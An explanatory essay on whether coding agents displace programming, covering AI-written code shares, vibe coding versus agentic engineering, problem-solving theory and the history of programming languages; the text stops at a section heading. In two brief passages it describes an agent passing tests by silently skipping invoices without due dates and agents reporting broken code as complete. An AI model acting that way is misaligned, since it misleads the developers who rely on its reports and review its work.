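# Will language models displace programming as a skill? Writing code and solving problems

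## What programming involves, and what displacing it would mean

A computer program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out, and programming is the work of getting a computer to do something new. For most of the history of computing, people wrote programs by hand in languages such as COBOL, Java or Python. That has changed quickly since 2022. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can produce more of it, can also write code, and they now write most of the code at several leading technology companies. Some people conclude that programming as a skill is coming to an end. Others reply that code was only ever a means of solving problems, and that the skill will survive in another form.

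People in this dispute often mean different things by "programming". Coding is writing the text of a program in a programming language. Programming includes working out what the computer must do and how, then coding and testing it. Software engineering also includes deciding what to build, reviewing changes, releasing and maintaining the software, and taking responsibility for it when others rely on it.

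### One change, from request to release

Suppose a small company sells bookkeeping software, and a customer asks for a list of overdue invoices. The customer has described a goal, but not how a computer would achieve it. Before anyone writes code, someone at the company has to decide whether the list is worth building and whether other customers would use it, which is part of software engineering.

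If the answer is yes, a developer records the task as an "issue" in the company's tracker, and the questions become more exact. Is an invoice overdue on the due date or the day after, and in whose time zone? Does it count if the client has paid all but a few cents? The answers make up a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to tell right behaviour from wrong. Suppose the developer decides that an invoice is overdue when its due date has passed in the customer's time zone and some of the balance remains unpaid. The developer must also choose a method, such as working out the list each time someone opens the page, or storing it and updating it overnight. All of this is programming, though none of it requires writing code.

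Writing the code may be the shortest step. In Python, the core logic could be a single line, `invoice.balance > 0 and today > invoice.due_date`, plus some code to fetch and display the invoices. The developer also writes tests, small programs that run the new code on invented cases (an invoice due yesterday, one due today, one paid in full) and compare the results with the specification.

Most teams keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, and share it on a platform such as GitHub. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual process. The developer works on a branch, a separate version of the code where changes don't affect anyone else's work, and saves each set of related changes as a commit, with a short description. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version.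 Colleagues read the code, ask for corrections and eventually merge it. Later the team packages the merged changes into a release, a numbered version with a list of what is new, and customers receive the changes.

A month later, another customer complains that the list includes invoices that clients are disputing. Somebody has to find the rule in the code, work out why it is there, and change it without breaking the reminder emails that now depend on it. Such maintenance is also software engineering, and it can go on for decades if the software stays in use.

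The distinction between programming and coding is older than language models. In *These are the days of miracle and wonder*, Cooper recalls how work was divided in the era of punched cards. An analyst talked to the customer, a designer planned the system, a programmer chose the algorithms and wrote a "coding specification", and a coder turned that into code. Compilers, which translate readable high-level languages into machine instructions, later took over much of the coder's work, and one person came to do both the programmer's and the coder's jobs. Cooper thinks that coding agents have now taken the coder's role and that the programmer's role stays with people.

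However, programmers have always decided part of what a program should do while writing it. Herbert Benington, an early writer on large programs whom Cooper quotes, thought coding should ideally be "a simple mechanical translation" but observed that in practice it exposed inconsistencies in the specification. In the bookkeeping example, perhaps nobody thinks about disputed bills until the person writing the code comes across a field called "disputed" in the database. Because deciding and writing overlap, it is hard to say how much a person gives up by handing the writing over.

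### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, change code, run tests and try again. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in *Agentic Much?*. A developer types a task, and a program called the harness sends it to the model with a list of tools the model may call. The model's reply can contain a tool call in a fixed format. The harness extracts the call, asks the developer's permission if the tool is sensitive, runs it, adds the result to the session record, and sends the whole record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete.

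For the overdue invoices, a session might go like this:

1. The agent searches the project for "invoice" and opens the files that turn up.
2. It writes a short plan: add the rule, add a page, add tests.
3. It edits the files and runs the tests.
4. Two tests fail, and the error message shows that some invoices have no due date.
5. The harness passes the error back to the model, which produces a correction that skips those invoices. The agent runs the tests again, and they pass.
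6. The agent saves a commit and, in some set-ups, opens a pull request.

A language model might get a billing program's tests to pass by making the program skip invoices that have no due date. Whether to skip them is a bookkeeping decision, and unless the developer reads the change carefully, the company will adopt it without anyone there having decided to.

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from the feedback in this loop. A compiler error or a failing test gives the model something definite to correct. A large project far exceeds the text a model can take in at once (its context window), so the agent has to search for the relevant parts. Teams help by keeping files in the project, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describe its layout, commands and conventions. The harness adds these files to the model's input automatically. Robbes and colleagues see them as a way to write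 down tacit knowledge, meaning what a team knows about its software that the code does not show.

Demirer and colleagues divide AI coding tools into three generations. The first, autocomplete, became widely available with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores them. The second generation, from early 2025, consists of agents that work alongside the developer. The developer describes a task, the agent edits several files and runs the tests, and the developer watches and approves. The third generation, agents that work alone, followed within months. GitHub introduced its own in May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as they would to a colleague, and it works on a remote machine and submits a draft pull request.

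In the bookkeeping example, autocomplete speeds up the typing. An agent working beside the developer does the coding and much of the testing, and an agent working alone can do everything between the issue and the pull request. Demirer and colleagues point out that the two kinds of agent overlap in practice. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can both work either way, and the two modes differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. In their model, none of the three generations does any of the release work, which is the last stage.

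Coding agents spread fast. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as guidance files and commits that list an agent as co-author. They estimate that between 22 and 29 percent of the projects had adopted agents by February 2026. The estimate does not measure how much of the code agents wrote, and it relies on traces, many of which developers can switch off.

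### How much code AI writes

In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two examples. In the first, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two to three days. In the second, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

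Work on this scale also appears in public code. Epoch AI, a research group, examined contributions to OpenAI's Codex repository and found that on a small but growing fraction of days, one contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours unaided. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

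The most discussed number is the share of code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put it at 25 percent of the company's new code in 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that engineers merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80 percent in spring 2026 and said it is hard to know what percentage AI does not write, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, found that some engineers at both companies had stopped writing code altogether.

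These figures measure different things. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but the company says that number includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines that reach production and that its records can trace to Claude. Ordinary software generates some of the remaining lines automatically. Meta set its targets as the share of code changes in which an agent assisted. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives the goal for certain groups as 55 percent in late 2025. The 99 percent figure in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* is the share of an average OpenAI engineer's AI output that comes from Codex rather than ChatGPT, so it leaves out whatever the engineer typed.

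Estimates from outside these companies are lower and less certain. The software firm Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers, and they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which cites both that survey and Google's figure, concludes that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the share of Google's code written by AI relevant, and that the company was tracking productivity and quality instead.

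The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of displacement. Compilers have produced nearly all the instructions that computers run for more than half a century without displacing programming. The share also depends on the total amount of code, which is growing. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent would still be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. The remainder would fall below the 2024 level only if Claude's share exceeded 87.5 percent. Anthropic's engineers plainly type much less than they used to, but the percentage alone does not show this.

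The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) add, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, that writing code was never most of the job. They cite a 2019 review in which developers spent 9 to 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study. They call this share "almost completely disconnected" from what matters for labour displacement.

That is a little too strong, because the figures do establish that machines now do most of the coding, in the narrow sense, at a few leading companies. In one respect the figures understate how much people hand over. They count lines of code, but programming also includes reading code, finding faults and adapting what exists, and agents do these things too. In SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between open-source developers and agents that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 19 percent of requests were for help in understanding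 existing code and 13 percent were for new code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it merges.

### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

A count of lines also doesn't show how closely people supervise the work. An 80 percent share could come from engineers who check every change or from engineers who check none. Both ways of working now have names, popularized by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and has since moved to Anthropic (Axios, *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026).

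Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025. Strictly, it means having an agent build software without reading the code. The user describes what they want, tries the result, and tells the agent if something looks broken. A year later, in a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, ‘Agentic Engineering’ is the Future*, Karpathy wrote that he had coined the term without much thought and that the practice had suited demos and throwaway projects: "It was good fun and it almost worked." He preferred "agentic engineering" for what professionals were doing by 2026. He chose "agentic" because developers mostly direct agents and seldom write code directly, and "engineering" because doing this well takes expertise that a person can learn and improve.

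Addy Osmani, an engineer at Google Cloud AI, describes the practice in more detail in the same Outlook Business account. The team writes a design document before prompting an agent and breaks the work into tasks with clear limits. The people on the team stay responsible for the result. Developers review the agent's output as strictly as a colleague's pull request and do not merge a module they cannot explain. Osmani considers testing the biggest difference from vibe coding, because without good tests an agent may report that a task is complete when the code is broken.

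Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two practices as ends of a spectrum, and much ordinary work seems to fall in between. A biologist may check an analysis script against a few results worked out by hand and never open the code. An engineer may read every line that affects payments and skim the rest. An agent's settings don't show which practice its user follows either. Robbes and colleagues observe that users who let an agent run any command without asking are either very trusting or very careful. The careful ones have first confined the agent to a sealed-off environment and written extensive tests.

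Supervising agents is also tiring, and some engineers may do it less carefully as the day goes on. Axios reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally worn out from watching several agents at once. The developer Simon Willison, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, has said that it exhausts him by eleven in the morning.

### Four senses of displacement

In *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI*, Bolici, Crowston and colleagues use the economist Francis Green's definition of a skill as something that produces value, that people can extend through training, and that society recognises. A new machine can affect any of these features without affecting the others. "Displacement" is as ambiguous as "programming", and in the dispute over programming it can refer to four different changes, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

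| Sense of displacement | What would have changed | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do the work | Agents carry out steps that people used to carry out | Records of who did each step, from specification to review, and of how often people had to step in |
| The skill adds less to the result | With the same agents, skilled people do hardly better than unskilled people | Experiments that give both groups the same task and tools, and judge what they produce |
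| Employers demand less of it | Firms hire fewer people for the skill, or pay them less | Vacancies, employment and wages, against an estimate of what would have happened without AI |
| People stop learning it | Fewer people acquire the ability or keep it up | Enrolment, and tests of what people can do without AI, repeated over several years |

For elevator operators, all four happened together. Automatic controls took over the work, an operator's skill no longer made the ride better, building owners stopped hiring, and nobody now trains for the job. Narayanan and Kapoor note that elevator operator is the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 United States census that automation eliminated. People who predict the end of programming often seem to have this rare pattern in mind.

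Telegraph operators lost their jobs for a different reason. Teleprinters mechanised some of the keying, but the occupation ended because customers found other ways to send messages. Fast, accurate keying was still useful for telegrams sent in Morse code, but demand for the skill collapsed with demand for those telegrams, and people stopped learning it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same mechanism at Chegg, a homework-help company that laid off staff after students turned to AI. The same could happen to software, since a shopkeeper who can ask an AI system which invoices are overdue may never buy a bookkeeping program that lists them.

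Mental arithmetic is a different case. Machines now do nearly all the sums that clerks and engineers once did in their heads, and few employers hire anyone for speed at addition, yet schools everywhere still teach arithmetic. The skill adds almost nothing to accuracy when someone has keyed in a sum correctly, but it helps a good deal when someone has misplaced the decimal point, because a person with a feel for numbers notices that the answer is ten times too large. How much a skill adds therefore depends on how often the machine's input or answer is wrong in a way that only a skilled person would catch. One such error is an agent dropping invoices that have no due date from the list.

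The claim that AI is displacing programming has twelve possible meanings, because each of the four senses of displacement can apply to coding, programming or software engineering. Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others. The company figures on AI-written code support only one, that machines are doing the work of coding, and only at a handful of firms.

The changes need not come in a fixed order. Students choose a course years before they look for work, so if many of them believe programming has no future, enrolment could fall while directing agents still requires skilled people. The fall would then be stronger evidence of what students expect than of what has happened to the skill.

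## Programming as a means to a goal

Many people who expect programming to survive start by observing that hardly anyone wants code for its own sake. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) makes this point about customers and users, who want their needs met, not necessarily by software. If programming is really problem solving, a machine that writes code has taken over only one step of it. Knowing the other steps, which researchers have studied since the 1950s, helps in judging that argument.

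### From a goal to a solution

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began writing computer programs that they intended as theories of human thought. One of these, the General Problem Solver of 1959, worked by means-ends analysis. Simon's own summary of the method appears in Shrager, Pitman and Golec's *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026), and it comes to four steps:

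1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an action that would reduce the difference.
3. If the action is possible now, take it. If it isn't, make the conditions it requires into a new, smaller goal.
4. Start again from the new state.

For instance, a traveller 300 miles from home can reduce the distance by taking a train. The train requires a ticket, so buying one becomes a subgoal.

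Simon soon applied the method to programming. His Heuristic Compiler of 1961 took a description of what a short routine should do and searched for instructions that would do it. In one example, the routine had to put the symbol for "minus" in a certain memory cell. The program compared the cell's starting contents with the required contents, found that one symbol had to replace another, and picked the instruction REPLACE. REPLACE takes the new symbol from a second cell, so the program set the subgoal of getting the symbol there and achieved it with the instruction LOAD. The two instructions formed a working routine. Shrager and colleagues ran the 1961 code again, leaving much of the detailed work to Anthropic's Claude Code. After a small repair, the code produced the same result.

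Simon never offered the Heuristic Compiler as a practical tool, and in 1984 he called systems of this kind "almost toy systems". In this example the program had only two operations to choose from, and someone had to describe the starting and finishing states exactly before it could begin.

The mathematician George Polya described problem solving more broadly in 1945. Harvey Mudd College's *Polya's "How to Solve It"* lists the stages as understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and reviewing the solution. Coding is mostly part of the third stage. To understand a problem, Polya told readers to ask what is unknown, what the data are and what condition the answer must meet.

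Outside mathematics those questions often have no ready answer. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists criteria for a well-structured problem, including a definite test for any proposed solution and a way to represent every state the solver might consider. Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria. The client mentions some rooms and a budget, and other requirements come up only as the work goes on. For example, the coldest likely winter temperature and the insulation begin to matter when the architect reaches the heating. At any moment the architect is working on a small and fairly definite problem, but the set of problems keeps changing.

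Simon concluded that much of the effort goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But he also thought that AI systems could handle ill-structured problems with kinds of process that researchers already knew, by combining a problem solver with a large memory that supplies new requirements as they become relevant. So although a coding agent seems to need a structured problem, his account doesn't imply that a programmer has to provide the structure.

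### A clinic with too many missed appointments

Suppose a clinic has 200 appointments a day, patients miss 24 of them, and the manager wants no more than 12 missed. The difference to reduce is 12 missed appointments a day, but the right action depends on why patients miss them. Suppose a receptionist phones 100 people who missed appointments and finds that 45 forgot, 25 tried to cancel but couldn't get through, 20 had no transport or couldn't leave work, and 10 had recovered or gone elsewhere.

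Most of the possible remedies need no code. The clinic could answer the phone at lunchtime, open in the evening, or shorten the wait for an appointment so that fewer patients recover before they are seen. It could also double-book some slots, which would keep the doctors busy but would not reduce missed appointments. Whether that counts as a solution depends on whether the manager is worried about idle doctors or untreated patients, which was not clear from the manager's original wish.

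Suppose the manager decides to start with the patients who forget their appointments. Phoning all 200 people a day at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours, so a program that sends text messages looks like less work. The clinic has no mobile number for a fifth of its patients, so collecting the missing numbers becomes a subgoal, which the receptionist can achieve by asking patients at the desk. The texts must also arrive early enough for a patient to cancel and someone else to take the slot, so the manager decides to send them two days ahead.

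Soloway (1986), in *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, described how expert programmers break a task into goals and meet each one with a "plan", a standard solution they know from earlier programs. His main example is a program that reads numbers until the user types 99999 and then prints their average. An expert knows a loop that keeps a running total, a loop that keeps a count, and a check that prevents division by zero if there were no numbers. Since the program reads each number only once, the expert has to merge the two loops into one.

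The core of the reminder program has a similar structure:

```python
sent = 0
for appt in appointments_on(today + timedelta(days=2)):
    if appt.cancelled or not appt.patient.mobile:
        continue
    send_text(appt.patient.mobile, reminder_for(appt))
    sent += 1
```

One plan goes through the list of appointments, another skips those that should get no message, and a third counts the messages. Each plan is simple, but the order matters. If the counting line came before the check, the program would report messages it never sent. Soloway describes a similar mistake in a student's program for averaging rainfall. The student wrote a correct check for negative numbers but put it before the main loop, so it caught only bad values at the start. Soloway reported that analyses of thousands of student programs showed that students had significant difficulty wherever they had to merge plans.

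He also thought that programmers produce two things, a mechanism for the computer and an explanation for whoever has to change it later. The code above shows that reminders go out two days ahead, but not that the clinic chose two days so it could refill cancelled slots. A later programmer who didn't know this might shorten the interval to one day. The computer scientist Peter Naur took this idea much further.

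In Polya's last stage, review, the clinic compares the result with its goal. After a month, missed appointments have fallen from 24 a day to 17. The program meets its specification and passes every test, but the manager still doesn't have what she wanted. She might next add a second phone line.

### The argument that the skill survives

Loukides (2023), in *Fearing the Wrong Thing*, gave an early version of the case for survival. He wrote that counting lines of code matters less than understanding problems in depth and working out how to solve them, and that programmers freed from the details could do more of both. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

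1. People value code for the goal it serves.
2. The valuable skill is therefore solving the problem.
3. That skill can be separated from writing code.
4. So automating the writing of code leaves the skill intact.

Customers largely do value code for its goal, but that also supports displacement, because people give up a means when they find a cheaper one. In his talk *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), the computer scientist Matt Welsh put the cost of an engineer at $1,200 a day and the cost of generating a day's output of 100 lines with GPT-3, an OpenAI model, at 12 cents. (The prices and quantities on his slides multiply to two cents.) This comparison covers only the typing, the part of the job that defenders of programming are happiest to give up. But a customer can apply the same reasoning to the whole program. If a second phone line would prevent more missed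 appointments for less money, the clinic has no reason to pay for reminder software.

Some programmers value code for its own sake. Big Medium's *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft* quotes one who had always found coding "an endlessly deep and rich domain" and now wanted to write a eulogy for it. LeadDev's *Nobody knows what programming will look like in two years* (2026) reports that some senior developers don't find AI-assisted coding interesting. Customers won't pay for a developer's enjoyment, and a few anecdotes can't show how common the feeling is. But enjoyment could still affect how many people become skilled, since people practise what they enjoy. If directing agents appeals to fewer people than coding did, fewer may learn to program, even if employers still want programmers.

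Many people, including Welsh, agree that the value lies in solving the problem. In *Interview with Matt Welsh* (Farrow and Welsh, 2023), he says that much of what makes a good programmer has little to do with programming, and more to do with communication, design and managing complexity. Loukides estimated that programmers spend about 20 percent of their time writing code. He reasoned that if AI made that part 50 percent more efficient, they would save about 10 percent of their time, and even if coding took no time, they would save only 20 percent.

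That ceiling holds only if AI saves no time on the other 80 percent. Loukides's list of the other work included testing, debugging and reviewing code, and agents now do a good deal of all three. If they also halved the time spent on this other work, the total saving would be 60 percent.

Solving the problem is also the work of several people. At the clinic, the receptionist found out why patients stayed away, and the manager decided what to do about it. The programmer contributed the loop, the check and perhaps some good questions. If solving the problem is what counts, a manager with a coding agent might be better placed than a programmer who knows nothing about clinics. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) compares the new division of labour to a printer, with implementation becoming abundant and engineers remaining responsible for specifying intent, choosing abstractions,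 producing evidence and deciding what to accept. The comparison does not establish that only engineers can do these tasks.

The third step, that the skill can be separated from writing code, is the hardest to judge. Soloway's account gives it some support, since beginners had little trouble with the vocabulary and grammar of a programming language and much more with combining the pieces into a program. An expert can also carry out the same plan in Pascal or in C, which suggests that the skill doesn't lie in writing out the code. But Soloway's plans are still plans for programs. Knowing how to keep a running total, for example, helps someone get a machine to do something but is little help to a receptionist who wants to know why patients stay away.

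Expertise seems to be tied to a subject. Soloway describes an experiment in which William Chase and Simon briefly showed chess players a board and asked them to recall where the pieces were. Masters remembered more than novices when the position was meaningful, but did no better when the pieces were placed at random. The masters had learned to recognise familiar groups of pieces. Experiments with programmers gave comparable results. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) argued that Newell and Simon's theory needed another concept, the strength of what a person has learned, to explain why people improve with practice. If that is right, programmers who are good at breaking a problem down owe some of that skill to the programs they have written.

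An experienced developer can plan the reminder program and leave the writing to an agent. This doesn't show that someone who has never written a program could learn to plan one equally well. But Soloway (1986) found little evidence that learning to code makes people better problem solvers in general. Pea and Kurland (1984) had already rejected that belief, along with the narrow view of programming as a collection of facts to memorise.

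People can also discover what the problem is by writing a program, as with the disputed invoices in the bookkeeping example. Simon observed that architects build models partly because a model reveals relations between the parts of a design that the plans do not. Running a program on real data can have the same effect. On its first day, the reminder program might send five texts to one phone because a mother has booked appointments for all her children. Someone then has to decide whether she should get one message or five, and whether a 16-year-old's reminder should go to a parent at all.

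If an agent had written the program, the manager would still find out about the five texts, because the mother would complain. The 16-year-old's reminder is harder to notice, because nothing looks wrong. People who have an agent write their programs still learn from mistakes that show in the program's behaviour, but a hidden choice can become policy without anyone noticing, as with the skipped invoices.

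The argument establishes that people who already know how to turn a goal into a program have an ability that does not depend on typing, and that coding agents do not take it away. But whether anyone will pay them for it depends on whether machines learn to do the rest of the work too, and on whether customers still need programs.

### Doing without the program

Welsh thinks that people eventually won't need programs to solve most problems. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* describes his early 2023 opinion piece, "The End of Programming", which predicted that AI systems would write most software and that people would train these systems instead of programming them. He went further in an interview with Farrow, arguing that programs exist because early computers could carry out only one basic instruction at a time, so people had to translate every problem into such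 instructions. Once a model can solve a problem directly, he argued, nobody needs to translate it. He expected this change to take roughly a decade.

This is a much stronger claim than the prediction that AI will write the code, which had largely come true at a few leading companies by 2026. At the clinic, a model would look at every appointment each day and decide whether to contact the patient, and there would be no reminder program.

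In *The End of Software Engineering*, Cao (2026) proposed something similar. In traditional software, people write the rules for every decision before the program receives any input. In what Cao calls agentic software, a model makes the decisions as it runs, in the same kind of loop that coding agents use. The agent may write thousands of lines of code and discard them when it has finished, so programs still run under Cao's proposal, unlike Welsh's. Cao soon moderated the claim, retitling the text *Agentic Software* and concluding that the old software engineering "is not ending" and is growing into something larger.

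Cao's main theoretical argument is that human capacity to reason about the interactions within a system stays fixed, whereas the capacity of models grows. If any two of a system's *n* components may or may not interact, there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of interaction. But no plausible growth in models could keep up with that number either, since ten components give about 35 trillion patterns and twenty give about 10^57. People manage large systems by dividing them into parts that interact in few ways, and models would presumably have to do the same.

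One advantage of discarding code after five minutes is that errors can't accumulate in it. Cao cites EvoClaw, a benchmark from early 2026, on which agents scored above 80 percent on isolated tasks and at most 38 percent when each change had to build on earlier ones, partly because early errors carried over into later work. But Cao's leading example of a self-improving agent, an open-source system called Hermes Agent, keeps some of its work. It saves procedures that have succeeded as reusable "skills" and repairs them when they fall short. These skills are very close to being programs, since they are saved and run again on new cases.

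Whether to write a script or call a model for each case depends partly on cost. The clinic has about 50,000 appointments in a year of 250 working days. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) on each appointment. Suppose also that an agent could write and test the script with 500,000 tokens, and that a person paid $50 an hour would spend an hour checking it. The highest price below is the one Welsh gave for GPT-3 in 2023, and the other two show the effect of cheaper models.

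| Price per 1,000 tokens | Model call for every appointment, one year | Script, including the check | Appointments after which the script is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $1,000 | $60 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 cents | $100 | $51 | 25,500 |
| 0.02 cents | $10 | $50.10 | 250,500 |

If tokens were the only cost, the script would pay for itself after 500 appointments, or two and a half days, whatever the price of tokens. As tokens get cheaper, the hour of human checking becomes nearly the whole cost of the script, and calling a model for every case looks cheap by comparison if we leave out the cost of checking its decisions. If staff spent a minute on one decision in every hundred, that checking would take more than eight hours a year and cost over $400, far more than the script.

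These costs are too small to decide the question for a clinic, but they would be large enough to decide it for a payment network with a billion transactions a day. Even at the lowest price in the table, the network would pay $200,000 a day.

Repeatability matters more to the clinic. The script always makes the same choice given the same record, but a model may not, because its output usually involves some randomness and because providers replace their models. If the model made one mistake in a thousand, the clinic would have 50 a year, with no obvious pattern. A script's mistakes tend to affect many patients at once. If it misread the dates from one booking system, every patient who had booked that way would go without a reminder. That would do more harm at first, but somebody would soon notice, and one correction would fix it for everyone.

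On the other hand, a model can handle cases that nobody foresaw. If a patient's record contains the note "deaf, please write to her son", a capable model will probably act on it, while the script will ignore it unless a programmer has written code to handle it.

A script is also easier to inspect than a model. Willison, in *Coding After Coders*, quotes a Clive Thompson article in which developers say they can keep an AI system tied to reality by making it run and test its code. The clinic can try the script on invented appointments before it contacts any patients, and a rule that works for one ordinary weekday appointment will work for the next. Testing a model on a thousand past appointments gives a useful error rate but doesn't show which patients it will get wrong. If a patient asks why no reminder came, someone can find the line of code responsible. A model can also give a reason, but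 that reason is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the decision.

Welsh accepts this loss. He says that studying an advanced AI system with classical methods is like looking at a brain under a microscope, and he thinks it would be fine for AI-written code to be a tangled mess as long as it worked. Rik Farrow, who interviewed him, objected that people would no longer be able to isolate a fault or try out a small change. Farrow also doubted that the model that produced the software should test it.

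Using a model without a lasting program therefore makes most sense where cases are few or very varied and a mistake does little harm. For example, the manager might ask once which weekday has the most missed appointments. An agent can write a few lines of code to find out, run them and delete them, and the manager need never know there was any code. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) raised this possibility for people who are not professional programmers. Researchers had mostly tried to help these people by teaching them enough code to do what they needed. Small jobs like this once gave people a reason to learn some programming.

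For the daily reminders, the clinic would probably do best with a script that goes through the appointments, sends the texts, and calls a model only to read the notes and the patients' replies. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) describes much of modern software as a similar hybrid of deterministic code and probabilistic behaviour. Somebody would still have to tell the model what to do when a note is unclear or a patient replies "maybe". When Loukides showed the publisher Tim O'Reilly some detailed prompts of this sort, O'Reilly responded that writing them was really programming.

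## Whether describing a program in English is still programming

If programming means getting a computer to do something new, then a clinic manager who types a request to an agent is programming, and O'Reilly was right about Loukides's prompts. But this definition only settles how to use the word. Anyone can type a request, and the dispute is whether writing a good one takes a skill that programmers have and most other people lack. The same question came up with many earlier programming languages, whose designers also wanted people to write something closer to algebra or English.

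### Languages that were supposed to end programming

In the early 1950s programmers wrote something close to the machine's own instructions. *Specifications for the IBM Mathematical FORmula TRANslating System* (Backus et al., 1954) described a planned system, FORTRAN, that would accept formulas in near-ordinary algebra and produce the instructions automatically. A program written by hand usually had at least five times as many characters as the FORTRAN version, and sometimes twenty times as many. Coding and debugging made up more than half the cost of solving a problem by computer, and the IBM team expected FORTRAN to "virtually eliminate" both. The original hope, according to *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957), was that the computer could "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did and without their errors.

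Half of that prediction came true, since compilers took over the coder's work of writing machine instructions. Programmers still had to debug, and "coding" came to mean writing FORTRAN.

Later designers had non-programmers in mind. The committee behind COBOL, which began work in 1959, expected novices to write the language and managers to read it, so COBOL has statements such as `ADD TAX TO INVOICE-TOTAL`. SQL, now the standard language for querying databases, started in the 1970s as SEQUEL, and its designers intended it for accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners. The user describes the records they want and leaves the search method to the database system. Later, "no-code" tools such as WordPress let people build a website without writing code.

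Meanwhile the number of programmers kept growing. Tim O'Reilly uses this history to argue that AI won't end programming either. He says each new layer ended one kind of programming. Assembly language, which uses short words for machine instructions, replaced flipping switches, and Windows spared most programmers from writing code for individual printers and modems. Each layer also made software cheaper, so people wanted more of it. After WordPress made simple websites easy to build, successful sites became more complicated, and programmers increasingly specialised in either the part users see or the part that runs on the server.

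O'Reilly gives no head counts. The occupation clearly grew, but its growth shows less than it seems to, because most new programmers never learned what their predecessors knew. O'Reilly calls the old skills "still useful but no longer essential". Someone whose skill in 1955 was writing machine instructions saw machines take over that work and employers lose interest in it. The growth also required demand for software to rise faster than programmers' productivity. O'Reilly supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive and creates twenty times as many uses for software. The world would then need twice as many programmers, but with only five times as many uses it would need half as many.

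The computer scientist David Parnas drew a different lesson from the same history in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had just resigned from a panel advising on a proposed American shield against nuclear missiles, because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. Some people put their hopes in "automatic programming", in which engineers would write a specification and a computer would find the program. Parnas replied that the phrase had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". The oldest paper he knew on the subject, from the 1940s, concluded that automatic programming was feasible. The phrase then meant using an assembler, which let people type a code such as CLA and had the computer punch the right holes in the paper tape. Later it meant using FORTRAN.

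Parnas also argued that writing a specification that describes an algorithm, or step-by-step method, is already writing a program. If the specification describes only the result, the computer has to find a method, and he expected the program to be hopelessly slow. That expectation is out of date, since language models often find efficient methods from descriptions of the result alone. But Parnas also observed that people make mistakes in describing results, just as they do in describing algorithms, and a better model does not remove that problem.

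Many programmers now see agents as the next layer of abstraction. In *AI is programming's next abstraction. What should we teach?*, Lerner (2026) takes this view after more than 30 years of teaching programming. He had not defined a single data structure in about a year of working with AI, and he reports getting more done with fewer bugs. In *The End of Coding?*, Dudycz (2026) is more sceptical. He changes a few phrases in a 1995 text promoting Java and gets a passable advertisement for coding with language models. He expects people to go on coding, but in a new, more structured language, because he finds prompts wordy and imprecise.

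The meaning of "programming" may shift again, as that of "coding" did. Chip Huyen, a writer on AI whom O'Reilly quotes, notes that "writing" once meant physically putting words on paper, which few people could do, and now means arranging ideas. But every earlier layer of abstraction still required somebody to state exactly what the computer should do. Whether English is another such layer depends on whether people can use it, instead of a programming language, to be that exact.

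### What a compiler guarantees

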